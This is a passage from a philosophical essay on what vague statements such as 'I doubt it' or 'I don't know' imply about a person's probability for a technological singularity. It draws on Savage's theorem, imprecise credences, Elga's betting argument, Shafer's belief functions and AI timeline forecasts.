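| One time in 1,000 | Almost nothing |

An observer who assumes the precaution is certain to work will conclude that she thinks the loss has less than one chance in a thousand. But if she thinks the precaution works only one time in a hundred, she could skip it even if she thought the loss was almost 10 percent likely. Similarly, people who do nothing to prepare for a singularity may think it won't happen, or they may expect it and see nothing useful to do. The calculation also assumes that she weighed the cost against the benefit. If she kept putting off the decision, or never heard of the precaution, her inaction sets no limit on how likely she thinks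 the loss is.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage showed how a large enough set of choices could determine an exact probability. His theorem, published in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), concerns a person's preferences among options whose results depend on how the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists its six axioms, which in plain terms are:

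| Axiom | What it requires of her |
|---|---|
| P1 | She can rank any two options (completeness), and her rankings never run in a circle (transitivity) |
| P2 | When she compares two options, she ignores circumstances in which both have the same result |
| P3 | She ranks results in the same order whatever the circumstances |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize |
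| P5 | She is not indifferent between all options |
| P6 | She can divide up the possible circumstances so finely that changing the result in any one part would not reverse a preference |

Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities fits the preferences of a person who meets all six conditions. Her preferences also determine how much she values each result, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. She always prefers the option with the higher expected value, calculated from those probabilities and values. The conditions do not assume that she has numerical degrees of belief.

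The numbers come from comparisons. If she would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads three times in a row than win the same prize when there is a singularity by 2100, she considers the singularity less likely than one in eight. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If she prefers a bet on the singularity to a bet that one of 204 of those sequences will come up, but would switch to the coin bet if it covered 205, her probability is between 0.1992 and 0.2002. More tosses would narrow the range. P6 ensures that there are always small enough events to compare. Without it, even a complete and consistent ordering might fit many sets of probabilities, or none.

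This procedure depends on completeness, because the person needs an answer to every one of these questions. Someone who says "I doubt it" has compared a singularity with the absence of one. She has probably never compared it with 204 sequences of coin tosses, and might have no answer if asked to.

Whether she must have an answer depends on what a preference is. If it is simply what she would choose, completeness is trivial, because she has to choose something. Yudkowsky relied on this in the 2006 conversation when he pointed out that people who say "I don't know" about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, still either sign up or don't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgment that one option is better, and that this judgment explains the choice. On that view she may have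 no preference, because she may not have made any such judgment.

Someone who has to choose between two bets may pick one without having judged how they compare. Suppose she must choose between a ticket that pays $100 if there is a singularity by 2100 and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. With 5 red balls she prefers the singularity ticket, and with 60 she prefers the urn ticket. With 30 she can't say which is better, so she just picks one. If she considered the tickets equally good at 30, one more red ball would make her prefer the urn ticket, but she still can't say which is better with 31 red balls, or with 40. She therefore didn't consider them equally good, and it would be wrong to infer from her hesitation that she gives a singularity by 2100 a probability of 0.30.

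One argument for completeness is that such gaps can cost her money. She might swap the urn ticket at 31 red balls for the singularity ticket, then swap that for the urn ticket at 30, considering neither new ticket worse than the one she gave up. She would end up with a ticket that is clearly worse than her first. But she did not prefer either swap, so she can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up. Someone with circular preferences has a more serious problem. She prefers every swap and would even pay a little to make one, so a trader could take her money again and again.

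Many philosophers therefore do not consider it irrational to have gaps. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey, who asked only that a person could fill them without breaking the other rules. In the example, she could do so by adopting any probability between 0.05 and 0.60. Her preferences commit her to those two limits, but not to any particular probability between them. The argument can usually establish only one or two such limits, not an exact probability.

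Real people also break P2. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first except that, in 66 percent of cases, both options now pay nothing instead of $2,400. P2 requires people to ignore those cases. Savage's theorem does not apply to anyone with both preferences, and many people who have them see nothing wrong with them on reflection.

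P3 is especially awkward for a singularity. A dollar may be worth much less after one, so each result has to specify whether a singularity has happened. But Savage also needs the person to rank options that pair any result with any circumstances. One such option gives her a quiet career in a world without thinking machines if a singularity happens. Nobody could offer her that option, and it is hard to see what preferring it to another would mean.

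### Having a probability and behaving as if one had it

If someone does meet all of Savage's conditions, her preferences match those of a possible person who has certain probabilities and maximizes expected value. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that this gives us any reason to think she has those probabilities herself. They point out that one can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one.

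They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain plan would do so, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Savage's method would assign him the same probabilities as before, though they no longer describe what he believes.

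One could rule this out by assuming that a credence just is whatever guides a person's choices in a certain way, but Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem does not supply this assumption and that psychology counts against it. Many people would sooner leave the room than brush a cockroach off the desk, though they know it is harmless, because their behavior reflects fear as well as belief. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised the case of a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. Nobody could work out his credences from his preferences, but he could still think rain more likely than snow.

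Preferences may also fit more than one set of beliefs. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* showed that preferences that meet the conditions also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, unless one assumes from the start that people maximize expected utility. For example, replacing every probability *p* with 9*p* + 1 gives degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10. A probability of 0.2 for a singularity becomes 2.8, and the 0.8 against it becomes 8.2. A person who subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the value of the result will make the same choices as someone who uses the original probabilities.

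In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott asks whether such alternatives describe different minds or the same mind in different notation. The scale from 1 to 10 seems to change only the notation, like giving a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. But some alternatives differ in substance. The low price of the 9-cent ticket on a singularity can reflect either doubt that one will happen or an expectation that money will be worth little afterward, and we can't tell which from a person's choices among such tickets.

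On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a practical answer to doubts about whether a number is really a probability. He supposes that Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 percent. Because the team is well calibrated, an oil trader would do better relying on its figures than guessing. If somebody insists that such a figure isn't a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. This is a good defense of figures that skilled forecasters have worked out and stated. It is a weaker defense of a figure that Nielsen or anybody else infers from a skeptic's passing remark, since the skeptic has never tested the figure and may not recognize it as hers.

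None of these objections shows that people lack degrees of confidence. Meacham and Weisberg themselves suggest starting from the everyday idea of confidence and letting psychologists make it more exact. On that approach, we attribute a probability to a skeptic the way we attribute any other state of mind, by interpreting what she says and does, and we can be wrong.

### "Unlikely" as a rough percentage

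Alexander also offers a simpler argument that needs no theorem. He imagines a team of experts who report that a Mars landing before 2050 is very unlikely. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but one can imagine a lucky trip to Pluto, while Andromeda would require entirely new physics. The team would need more and more phrases to mark such differences, and readers would have to guess what each one meant. Percentages can mark them with a hundred options instead of two or four. On this view, "unlikely" is already a percentage with less detail, so it makes no sense to accept the word but object to the number.

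Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani replied in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast Increments. Alexander had written that people who ban percentages cripple others' ability to communicate, and Chugg and Masrani said that his interpretation of probability does the same. They think it is insane for "50 percent" to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea. They also quote the forecaster Michael Story, who thinks that a government facing a new disease needs an explanation of how it spreads and what to do about it, not just a percentage. This is a good point, but it gives no reason to prefer the word "unlikely" to a number, because the word doesn't explain anything either.

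Research on such words confirms that they are vague. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reports that the European Food Safety Authority defines "unlikely" as 10 to 33 percent, the UN's climate panel as 0 to 33 percent, and NATO as 10 to 40 percent. The climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10 percent, but the same phrase means 5 to 20 percent in the US intelligence guidelines that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). An event with a probability of 15 percent is therefore "very unlikely" under the US guidelines but "unlikely" under the climate panel's definitions.

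Readers without a guideline differ even more. Teigen mentions a study in which people took "not certain" to mean anything from 5 to 70 percent. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands medical risks. The average figure people gave for "rare" ranged from 7 to 21 percent across studies. On European drug labels, "rare" means between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, so typical readers overestimated the risk about a hundredfold or more.

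Experts disagree with one another as well. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters what they meant by "likely." Ten of them gave 50 percent or less, and one considered an avalanche likely if it would happen on 8 slopes out of 100. An avalanche forecaster may well find 8 percent alarmingly high and so choose a word that sounds alarming. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that each person uses such words fairly consistently, but other studies have found that a person's usage changes with context.

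The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often used "unlikely" and "improbable" for outcomes that never occurred. They took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. So a skeptic who calls a singularity unlikely may mean that it has a 20 percent chance, while her listeners think she means it won't happen.

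These findings show that the words are imprecise, as Alexander says, but the words also convey things that percentages don't. Teigen points out that "possible" and "not certain" can express similar expectations while drawing attention in opposite directions. If two people both put a singularity at 30 percent, one could call it "quite possible" and sound like an enthusiast, while the other could call it "doubtful" and sound like a skeptic. Politeness also affects word choice. Doctors sometimes call a tumor "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Someone who converts a remark into a percentage may therefore be measuring the speaker's attitude or politeness instead of her estimate of the probability.

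### Four ways to dismiss a singularity

We can now ask what four common remarks imply about Nielsen's original question of whether there will be a singularity within a hundred years.

"I doubt it" implies a probability below 50 percent, but no lower limit. A person who puts the chance at 40 percent can say it sincerely, and it may also be a polite way of saying "certainly not."

"Not in my lifetime" depends on the speaker's age. Suppose she means that the probability is less than 10 percent in the years she has left, and that she considers a singularity equally likely in every year in which it has not yet happened. If she expects to live for another 60 years, her probability for the whole century is below about 16 percent. If she expects to live for 15, it could be as high as 50 percent, since

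1 − 0.9^(100/15) ≈ 0.50.

A skeptical student and a skeptical grandmother can both say "not in my lifetime" with the same confidence and still disagree widely about the probability of a singularity this century. If the grandmother expects progress to speed up after her death, her remark puts no useful limit on her probability for the century.

"Nobody can say" is a claim about what people know, and it implies no limit on the probability. Nobody can say whether a particular lottery ticket will win, yet its chance may be one in a million, so the phrase does not imply a probability near the middle of the scale, though it may sound like one. The commenter who called Nielsen's probabilities extremely premature was saying something close to "nobody can say".

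Nielsen had in mind remarks like "It's nonsense." If the speaker means that the arguments are bad, or that the word "singularity" refers to nothing definite, the remark implies no limit on the probability. If she means that the event won't happen, he is right that she gives it a low probability, because nobody calls a 40 percent possibility nonsense, but how low is unclear. Nielsen's own range for a reasonable person started at 0.2 percent, so a skeptic who would put the chance at 1 or 2 percent can call the singularity nonsense in the ordinary sense of the word and still be inside that range.

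Nielsen's complaint that such skeptics cannot justify their position therefore applies only to those who mean a probability below 0.2 percent. To identify them, he would have to ask something more exact, such as whether they would risk $499 to win $1 on there being no singularity within the century. That bet favors only people who put the probability of a singularity below 0.2 percent. He would then no longer have to guess what they mean by "nonsense," although their answers would also depend on what they expect money to be worth after a singularity.

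## Whether "I don't know" is itself a probability

"I doubt it" puts an upper limit on a person's probability, but someone who answers "I don't know" seems to have given no opinion at all. Yudkowsky gave roughly this answer to the mathematician John Baez, who published an interview with him in 2011. Yudkowsky later recalled that when Baez asked about timescales, he replied that he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make something up. He thought it was much harder to guess when an intelligence explosion would happen than whether it would.

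One participant in an online discussion accused Yudkowsky of hypocrisy, because in the 2006 conversation about the apple tree he had called "I don't know" a screen that people put up before doing whatever they feel like. Another participant defended him, writing that the 2006 conversation was about refusing to assign any probability distribution (a set of probabilities spread over the possible answers). Refusing to assign a distribution narrower than the evidence allows, the defender wrote, is "entirely different." The defender also recalled, without being sure of the year, that Yudkowsky spent about half of his planning effort on a singularity before 2040 and half on a later one. Someone replied that they accepted the distinction but doubted that "50% before 2040" was very spread out.

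That doubt seems right. Someone in 2011 who gave a singularity a probability of about 2.4 percent each year, provided it had not already happened, would have given it an even chance by 2040. Chalmers would have disagreed, since he had said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades. Yet both could truthfully have said that they didn't know when a singularity would come. Yudkowsky could therefore decline to name a date and still have probabilities, but nobody could tell from his answer what they were.

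### Fifty-fifty

Some people take "I don't know" to mean 50 percent. In the online discussion *Unknown unknowns*, one person argued that a real "I don't know" about cryonics would mean even odds, and that anyone who gives it a lower probability must have information that makes it look unlikely. Another doubted that people who use the phrase mean anything so sensible.

For a singularity, this reading leads to absurd results. Suppose a woman doesn't know whether there will be one by 2050, by 2100 or by 2500, and gives each a probability of 50 percent. A singularity by 2050 is also a singularity by 2100 and by 2500, so the three probabilities can be equal only if she gives zero probability to the first one happening between 2050 and 2500. Treating her ignorance as 50 percent would therefore make her certain that if no singularity happens by 2050, none will happen for the next 450 years.

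Yudkowsky also disagreed that "I don't know" means a probability of 50 percent. In 2006 he considered how to guess the name of an alien he knew nothing about. He would spread his probability evenly over all possible names, leaving very little for any one. He didn't know whether the alien was called "Vkktor Blackdawn", but he would have bet heavily against it.

Fifty percent is the right probability when the two possible answers to a question are alike in every relevant way. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about that, but everyone can see that odd and even numbers are equally common. Nothing similar makes "there will be a singularity by 2100" and "there won't" equally probable.

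### An even spread

Yudkowsky's method for the alien's name is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. According to *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it extensively to justify treating complete ignorance as a uniform probability. But one can usually list the possibilities in more than one way, which is a problem for the principle.

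Suppose a forecaster knows only that an event will happen between 1 and 100 years from now, and wants the probability that it happens within ten years. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, the answer is about 9 percent, because the period from year 1 to year 10 covers 9 of the 99 years. But she may feel just as ignorant about the order of magnitude, and have no reason to prefer "1 to 10 years" to "10 to 100 years." If she spreads her probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time instead, each range gets 50 percent.

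She could also be ignorant about speed. Suppose that researchers have a fixed amount of work to do and get through it at a steady but unknown rate. If they finish in one year, they do all of it per year, and if they finish in 100 years, they do a hundredth of it per year. They finish within ten years if they do at least a tenth per year. An even spread over the possible rates gives this a probability of

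(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

The result also depends on the latest date she allows.

| Spread evenly over | Probability of the first ten years, if the limit is 100 years | If the limit is 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| The logarithm of the waiting time | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| The rate of progress | 91 percent | 90 percent |

Someone could defend using the logarithm by arguing that it treats every doubling of the waiting time alike, which suits a quantity whose scale is unknown. But that is a judgment about the kind of quantity the waiting time is, and it doesn't follow from ignorance. They would also have to set a shortest and a longest waiting time, because probability spread evenly over endless orders of magnitude could not add up to 1.

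The principle also treats a lack of preference as indifference. According to *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, this is necessary only if one insists on representing every state of belief by a single probability distribution.

### A wide distribution

Many forecasters who say they don't know when advanced AI will arrive still have a probability distribution over dates, and they base it on something other than treating every date as equally likely. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord put the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. That leaves about a 10 percent chance that it arrives within three years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a century.

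Ord also reported the probability distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a well-known proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27 percent chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

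Ord imagined Kokotajlo explaining his distribution to an intelligent policymaker, who would reply that Kokotajlo apparently has no idea when it will happen. Ord thought this reply summarized both distributions pretty well, and much better than "4 years," which almost everyone would take to mean between three and five. He added that the reply understates how much information they contain.

"I don't know" leaves out much of the information in these forecasts. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution gave 35 percent to the American presidential term after the current one, whereas an even spread over the 25 terms in a century would give each 4 percent. Ord's own distribution looks more like an even spread over the logarithm of the number of years, from 1 to 100, which has a median of ten years. But that spread gives 24 percent to the first three years, and Ord gave them 10 percent. Someone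 who puts the probability of transformative AI by 2038 at 1 percent disagrees sharply with Ord, even if both say they have no idea when it will come.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2006 conversation explained how people can know this much and still say "I don't know." The commenter imagined being 95 percent sure that a box weighs between 10 and 50 pounds. Asked for its weight, the commenter would say "I don't know," because the range is too wide for most purposes. But if asked only whether the box was under a carrier's 70-pound limit, the commenter could answer confidently. Ord's distribution is similarly too wide for choosing a date, but it is quite useful for deciding whether to prepare for the next ten years.

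It is harder to say how much knowledge is behind the distribution. Ord argues for a wide distribution because intelligent, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow one would have to assume that few of them see more clearly than she does. Most of these people also have wide distributions. Ord's argument is good if the experts know something and disagree because each has a different piece of the truth. If they are all guessing, a mixture of their forecasts describes only their guesses.

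Ord mentions that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The forecasters may have learned a great deal from the AI systems of those years, or they may have based their first forecast on very little evidence. Both are probably true, since new evidence changes people's forecasts most when they start with little. Someone who had called the earlier forecast premature could reasonably cite that fall as support.

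### Ranges and committees

A wide distribution over dates still contains an exact probability for every deadline, such as the 50 percent that Ord's gives to the years up to 2038. People who find this too precise can use an imprecise credence, which is a set or interval of probabilities. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all argued that an imprecise credence is sometimes the right response to poor evidence, and not only a concession to human limitations. In a passage quoted in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), Joyce wrote that people's beliefs should be no more definite than their evidence.

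Elga, who disagrees with them, illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls objects out of a bag. The first three are a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An observer has no relevant statistics or obvious symmetry for working out the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Any exact answer seems wrong, and more computing power would not help, because the observer lacks evidence.

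The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a person's imprecise credence as a committee. Each member assigns an exact probability to every claim, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for a singularity by 2100 range from 0.1 to 0.8, the person believes that it is at least 10 percent and at most 80 percent likely, but has no view on whether it is more likely than not. When the person learns something, each member revises their probabilities by the ordinary rule.

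A committee can express comparisons that intervals leave out. Suppose the members' probabilities for a singularity by 2050 run from 0.05 to 0.5, and this interval overlaps with the one for 2100. The intervals alone don't show which the forecaster thinks is more probable. But no member can give the earlier deadline a higher probability than the later one, so she can be sure that a singularity by 2100 is at least as probable as one by 2050, even if she is unsure of both probabilities.

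Another commenter on the 2006 conversation suggested that market prices could reveal how imprecise a person's estimate is. The commenter imagined offering to buy a ticket on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 presidential election at 23 or sell it at 29, but to buy one on somebody recovering from cryonic suspension by 2040 at 8 or sell it at 44. The gap is 6 points for the election and 36 for cryonics, so other people can see that the trader is less sure of the right odds for cryonics.

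Someone objected that this was irrational, because a trader who thinks an event has more than a 25 percent chance should buy at 25, and one who thinks it has less should sell. A third person replied that people reasonably dislike risk and that trading costs money. These reasons justify the gap but also make it weaker evidence of an imprecise credence, since a cautious trader who is certain that the right price is 26 may quote the same two prices. Traders also have reason to leave a gap if they suspect that anyone eager to trade with them knows more than they do.

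Levi therefore distinguished people who have an exact credence but cannot find or report it exactly from people whose credence is itself indeterminate. A thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows how the second state could affect choices. An urn holds 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow." If they go by expected winnings, the first preference implies that they give blue a probability below one third, and the second implies a probability above one third. No single number fits both preferences, but a person can have both if they give blue the whole range from 0 to two thirds and prefer known odds to unknown ones. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people have these preferences because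 they suspect whoever filled the urn of cheating.

An interval's endpoints raise the problem of precision again. A person who cannot say why her credence is 0.20 instead of 0.22 will find it about as hard to say why her interval starts at 0.10 instead of 0.11. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a defense of imprecise beliefs, concedes that the exact boundaries are arbitrary but considers them less arbitrary than a single number. It also argues that the figure someone would give if forced to answer need not be what she believes. Aaronson's gunpoint guess of "many more centuries or millennia" is a good example, since he later said he had given such a number "as a game."

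### Elga's two bets

People have to act even when they have only an interval for a probability, and critics have argued that their choices then reveal exact credences. Baez discussed such a situation in the comments on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, when he had recently stopped working on quantum gravity and abstract algebra and was looking for a more practical subject. He wrote that people make many important decisions only once, without time to list all their options or rank the ones they know about. Another commenter asked how he could justify choosing A over B if he didn't know how to rank them.

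Baez could answer that he has a reason to reject an option only if a better one is available, and that he may pick either when neither is better. Elga tries to show that this freedom gets people into trouble. He imagines someone who knows in advance that she will be offered two bets on an event in quick succession, and who will not change her mind about the event in between. She values every dollar equally. The bets below apply his argument to a singularity by 2100, ignoring its possible effect on the value of money.

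| | Singularity by 2100 | No singularity by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | loses $10 | wins $15 |
| Bet B | wins $15 | loses $10 |
| Both bets | wins $5 | wins $5 |

Someone with an exact credence will accept bet A if her credence is below 60 percent and bet B if it is above 40 percent. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so she will never refuse both bets. But someone whose credence runs from 10 to 80 percent has no clear reason to accept either. If each bet is optional for her, she may refuse A and then B and end up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga considers refusing both irrational, whatever she thinks about singularities.

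She could avoid it by always betting as if her credence were the midpoint of the interval, 45 percent. Then she would value a $100 ticket on a singularity at exactly $45. Elga objects that if her evidence is too poor to support an exact credence, it should also be too poor to support an exact price. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions. One way is for her to compare the four possible plans before the first offer: accepting both bets, only A, only B or neither. Every member of her committee prefers accepting both to accepting neither, so she rules out accepting neither. If she then refuses A, she does so planning to accept B.

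A defender of Elga could ask why the bettor should stick to her plan. Once bet A is gone, she faces the same bet B she would have been free to refuse if she had never been offered A. But people often have reasons to finish what they have planned, and refusing B would leave her with a result she had already rejected. Remembering her plan seems less demanding than having an exact probability for everything. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, adds that exact credences have serious difficulties of their own with agnosticism.

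Elga's argument, like the Dutch book argument, does not favor one exact credence over another, and he says that two people with the same evidence might rationally have different ones. If he is right, a perfectly rational critic of Nielsen would have an exact credence, but present knowledge might still not support that number.

### Why total ignorance cannot learn

A wider interval can express more ignorance, and total ignorance seems to call for the whole range from 0 to 1. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* describes Walley's argument for this. If a person is equally ignorant about all the possibilities, and that ignorance does not change when the possibilities are divided more finely, then only the whole range can represent it. Using the whole range avoids the contradictory answers that the principle of indifference gives, but it has a serious drawback.

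Suppose that researchers make a discovery that was ten times more likely if a singularity is coming this century than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each member of the committee multiplies their odds of a singularity by ten. A member who started at 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, now has odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.09. A member who started at 0.9 goes to about 0.99. The table shows how their probabilities change after further independent discoveries of the same strength.

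| Discoveries | Someone who started with 0.01 to 0.9 | Someone who started with 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| One | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| Two | 0.50 to 0.999 | 0 to 1 |
| Three | 0.91 to 0.9999 | 0 to 1 |

With the narrower starting range, the discoveries change the person's opinion, though after the first one she is no more precise than before. By the third she considers a singularity very likely. With the whole range, her opinion never changes. Each probability in the range rises, but a lower one always rises to take its place. After the first discovery, for example, the probability that is now 1 percent was previously about 0.1 percent. A person who starts with no view at all could therefore still have none after decades of accumulating evidence.

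Someone who starts from total ignorance may learn almost nothing from evidence, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with an urn from which someone draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back. If the first ball is red, she can rule out that red is impossible, but on the standard account she may learn nothing further, however many more red balls she draws. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) calls this way of updating from total ignorance "practically useless."

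The reader of Nielsen's post who offered a range from one in a billion to 999,999,999 in a billion narrowly avoids this problem. Raising the bottom of that range to one half would take nine independent discoveries, each ten times more likely if a singularity is coming than if it isn't. Few questions about the future get that much evidence before they are settled.

Walley thought inertia was just what total imprecision amounts to, and Joyce was also willing to accept it. Susanna Rinard has argued instead that a completely imprecise credence isn't a possible state of mind, so nobody starts with one. Her argument fits the case of a singularity quite well, because anyone who understands the question knows something about computers, how often inventions disappoint and how people have coped with earlier upheavals. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General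 framework* (2022) also says that it must be rare for investigators to be completely ignorant of what they are studying.

But a person who starts with a narrower range has to justify its ends. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma for people who think that beliefs should reflect only evidence. If they leave out any probability that the evidence doesn't exclude, they are relying on something other than evidence. Roger White and Aron Vallinder have argued that if they leave out none, new evidence won't narrow their range. Vallinder thinks this problem arises in many cases besides complete ignorance.

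*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* proposes giving the person a further set of confidences about which committee members describe the urn best. Drawing red balls then increases her confidence in members who expected them. A cruder method with a similar effect is to dismiss members who predicted the evidence badly. Suppose the discovery had a probability of 0.5 if a singularity is coming and 0.05 if it isn't. Each member then gave the discovery a probability between 0.05 and 0.5, which was higher the more they expected a singularity. If she dismisses everyone who gave it less than 0.1, the remaining members are those who initially gave a singularity a probability above about 0.11. After they update on the discovery, their probabilities for a singularity range from about 0.56 to 1.

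She has now learned something, but perhaps too much, since a single discovery has taken her from having no view to considering a singularity more likely than not. If she had set the cutoff at 0.06 instead of 0.1, her new range would have started at about 0.19. Her conclusion therefore depends on the cutoff, as it would have depended on a choice of starting range, and she has no more evidence for one than for the other.

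### Suspending judgment

Perhaps someone who says "I don't know" has no credence at all, not even an imprecise one. The philosopher Jane Friedman argued in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgment is an attitude toward a question, and more than a lack of belief. Someone who has thought about whether the singularity will happen and left the question open has suspended judgment, while someone who has never heard of it only lacks a belief either way.

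Friedman also denied that suspending judgment is the same as having a middling credence. Suppose a man has no evidence about ten unrelated claims and suspends judgment on each. If that meant giving each a probability of one half, he would have to give the claim that all ten are true a probability of 1 in 1,024. Friedman thinks he could still reasonably suspend judgment on that combined claim, since he has no evidence about any part of it. If she is right, a person can suspend judgment on a claim while giving it a probability of one half or of about 0.1 percent.

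He arguably has a reason to reject the combined claim, since ten separate things would all have to be true. But people suspend judgment even on very improbable things, as many do about whether a particular lottery ticket will win. So if someone suspends judgment about a singularity, we learn little about what probability she gives it, and we can't conclude that she lacks one.

We can learn more from her answers to other questions. A person with no credence about when a singularity will happen should be no more surprised by one tomorrow morning than by one in the twenty-third century, but almost everyone would be. The commenter who called Nielsen's probabilities extremely premature would presumably have been astonished by a singularity the next day, and so must have given it a low probability. That doesn't limit the probability for the next hundred years, about which the commenter could still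 have had no view.

### Evidence for neither side

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that probabilities fail to separate a lack of support for a claim from support for its denial. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Suppose a skeptic says that there is no evidence for a singularity this century and that its probability is therefore 1 percent. She has also assigned a 99 percent probability to there being no singularity this century. If there is no evidence either way, that conclusion is no better supported than the claim she doubts.

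In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), Norton argued that complete neutrality cannot be a probability at all. Suppose that the evidence is equally neutral about a singularity in the 2050s, a singularity in the 2060s and a singularity in either decade, and let *I* be the value that expresses this neutrality. A first singularity can't happen in both decades, so the rules of probability require

*I* = *I* + *I*,

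which is true only if *I* is 0. But if the evidence is also neutral about whether there will be *no* singularity in the 2050s, that gets the value 0 as well, when the rules require it to be 1.

One can deny that anybody's evidence is ever that neutral, since a singularity has more opportunities to occur in two decades than in one. Norton's argument is also about how strongly evidence supports a claim, and a person could have a credence that the evidence doesn't support. His view therefore helps a critic who says that no evidence supports 20 percent, but not one who says that nobody can be 20 percent confident.

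Belief functions, which the statistician Glenn Shafer developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), measure support for a claim separately from support for its denial. *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) explains that the value of a claim represents the amount of evidence for it, and the value of its denial represents the amount of evidence against it. The two values can add up to less than 1, and under total ignorance both are 0. The claim's plausibility is 1 minus the support for its denial.

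For example, suppose a reader gives an enthusiast's argument for a singularity this century a 30 percent chance of being sound, and a skeptic's argument against it a 20 percent chance. An unsound argument is no evidence either way, and she treats the two arguments as independent except that they cannot both be sound. Under Shafer's method, she calculates as if they were fully independent, discards the case where both are sound, and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent.

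| Which arguments are sound | Before discarding | After scaling up |
|---|---|---|
| Only the enthusiast's | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Only the skeptic's | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Impossible |

The support for a singularity is 0.26 and the support against it is 0.15. The remaining 0.60 supports neither. These three numbers describe the reader's situation better than "26 percent" alone, which would treat the weakness of the enthusiast's argument as evidence against a singularity.

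Belief functions also allow a person who starts in total ignorance to learn. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) points out that total ignorance in Shafer's theory is formally equivalent to the set of all possible probabilities, the committee that never changes its range. But Shafer's rule for combining evidence does not require each member of that committee to update separately. If the reader starts with no support on either side and hears only the enthusiast's argument, the support for a singularity rises from 0 to 0.3.

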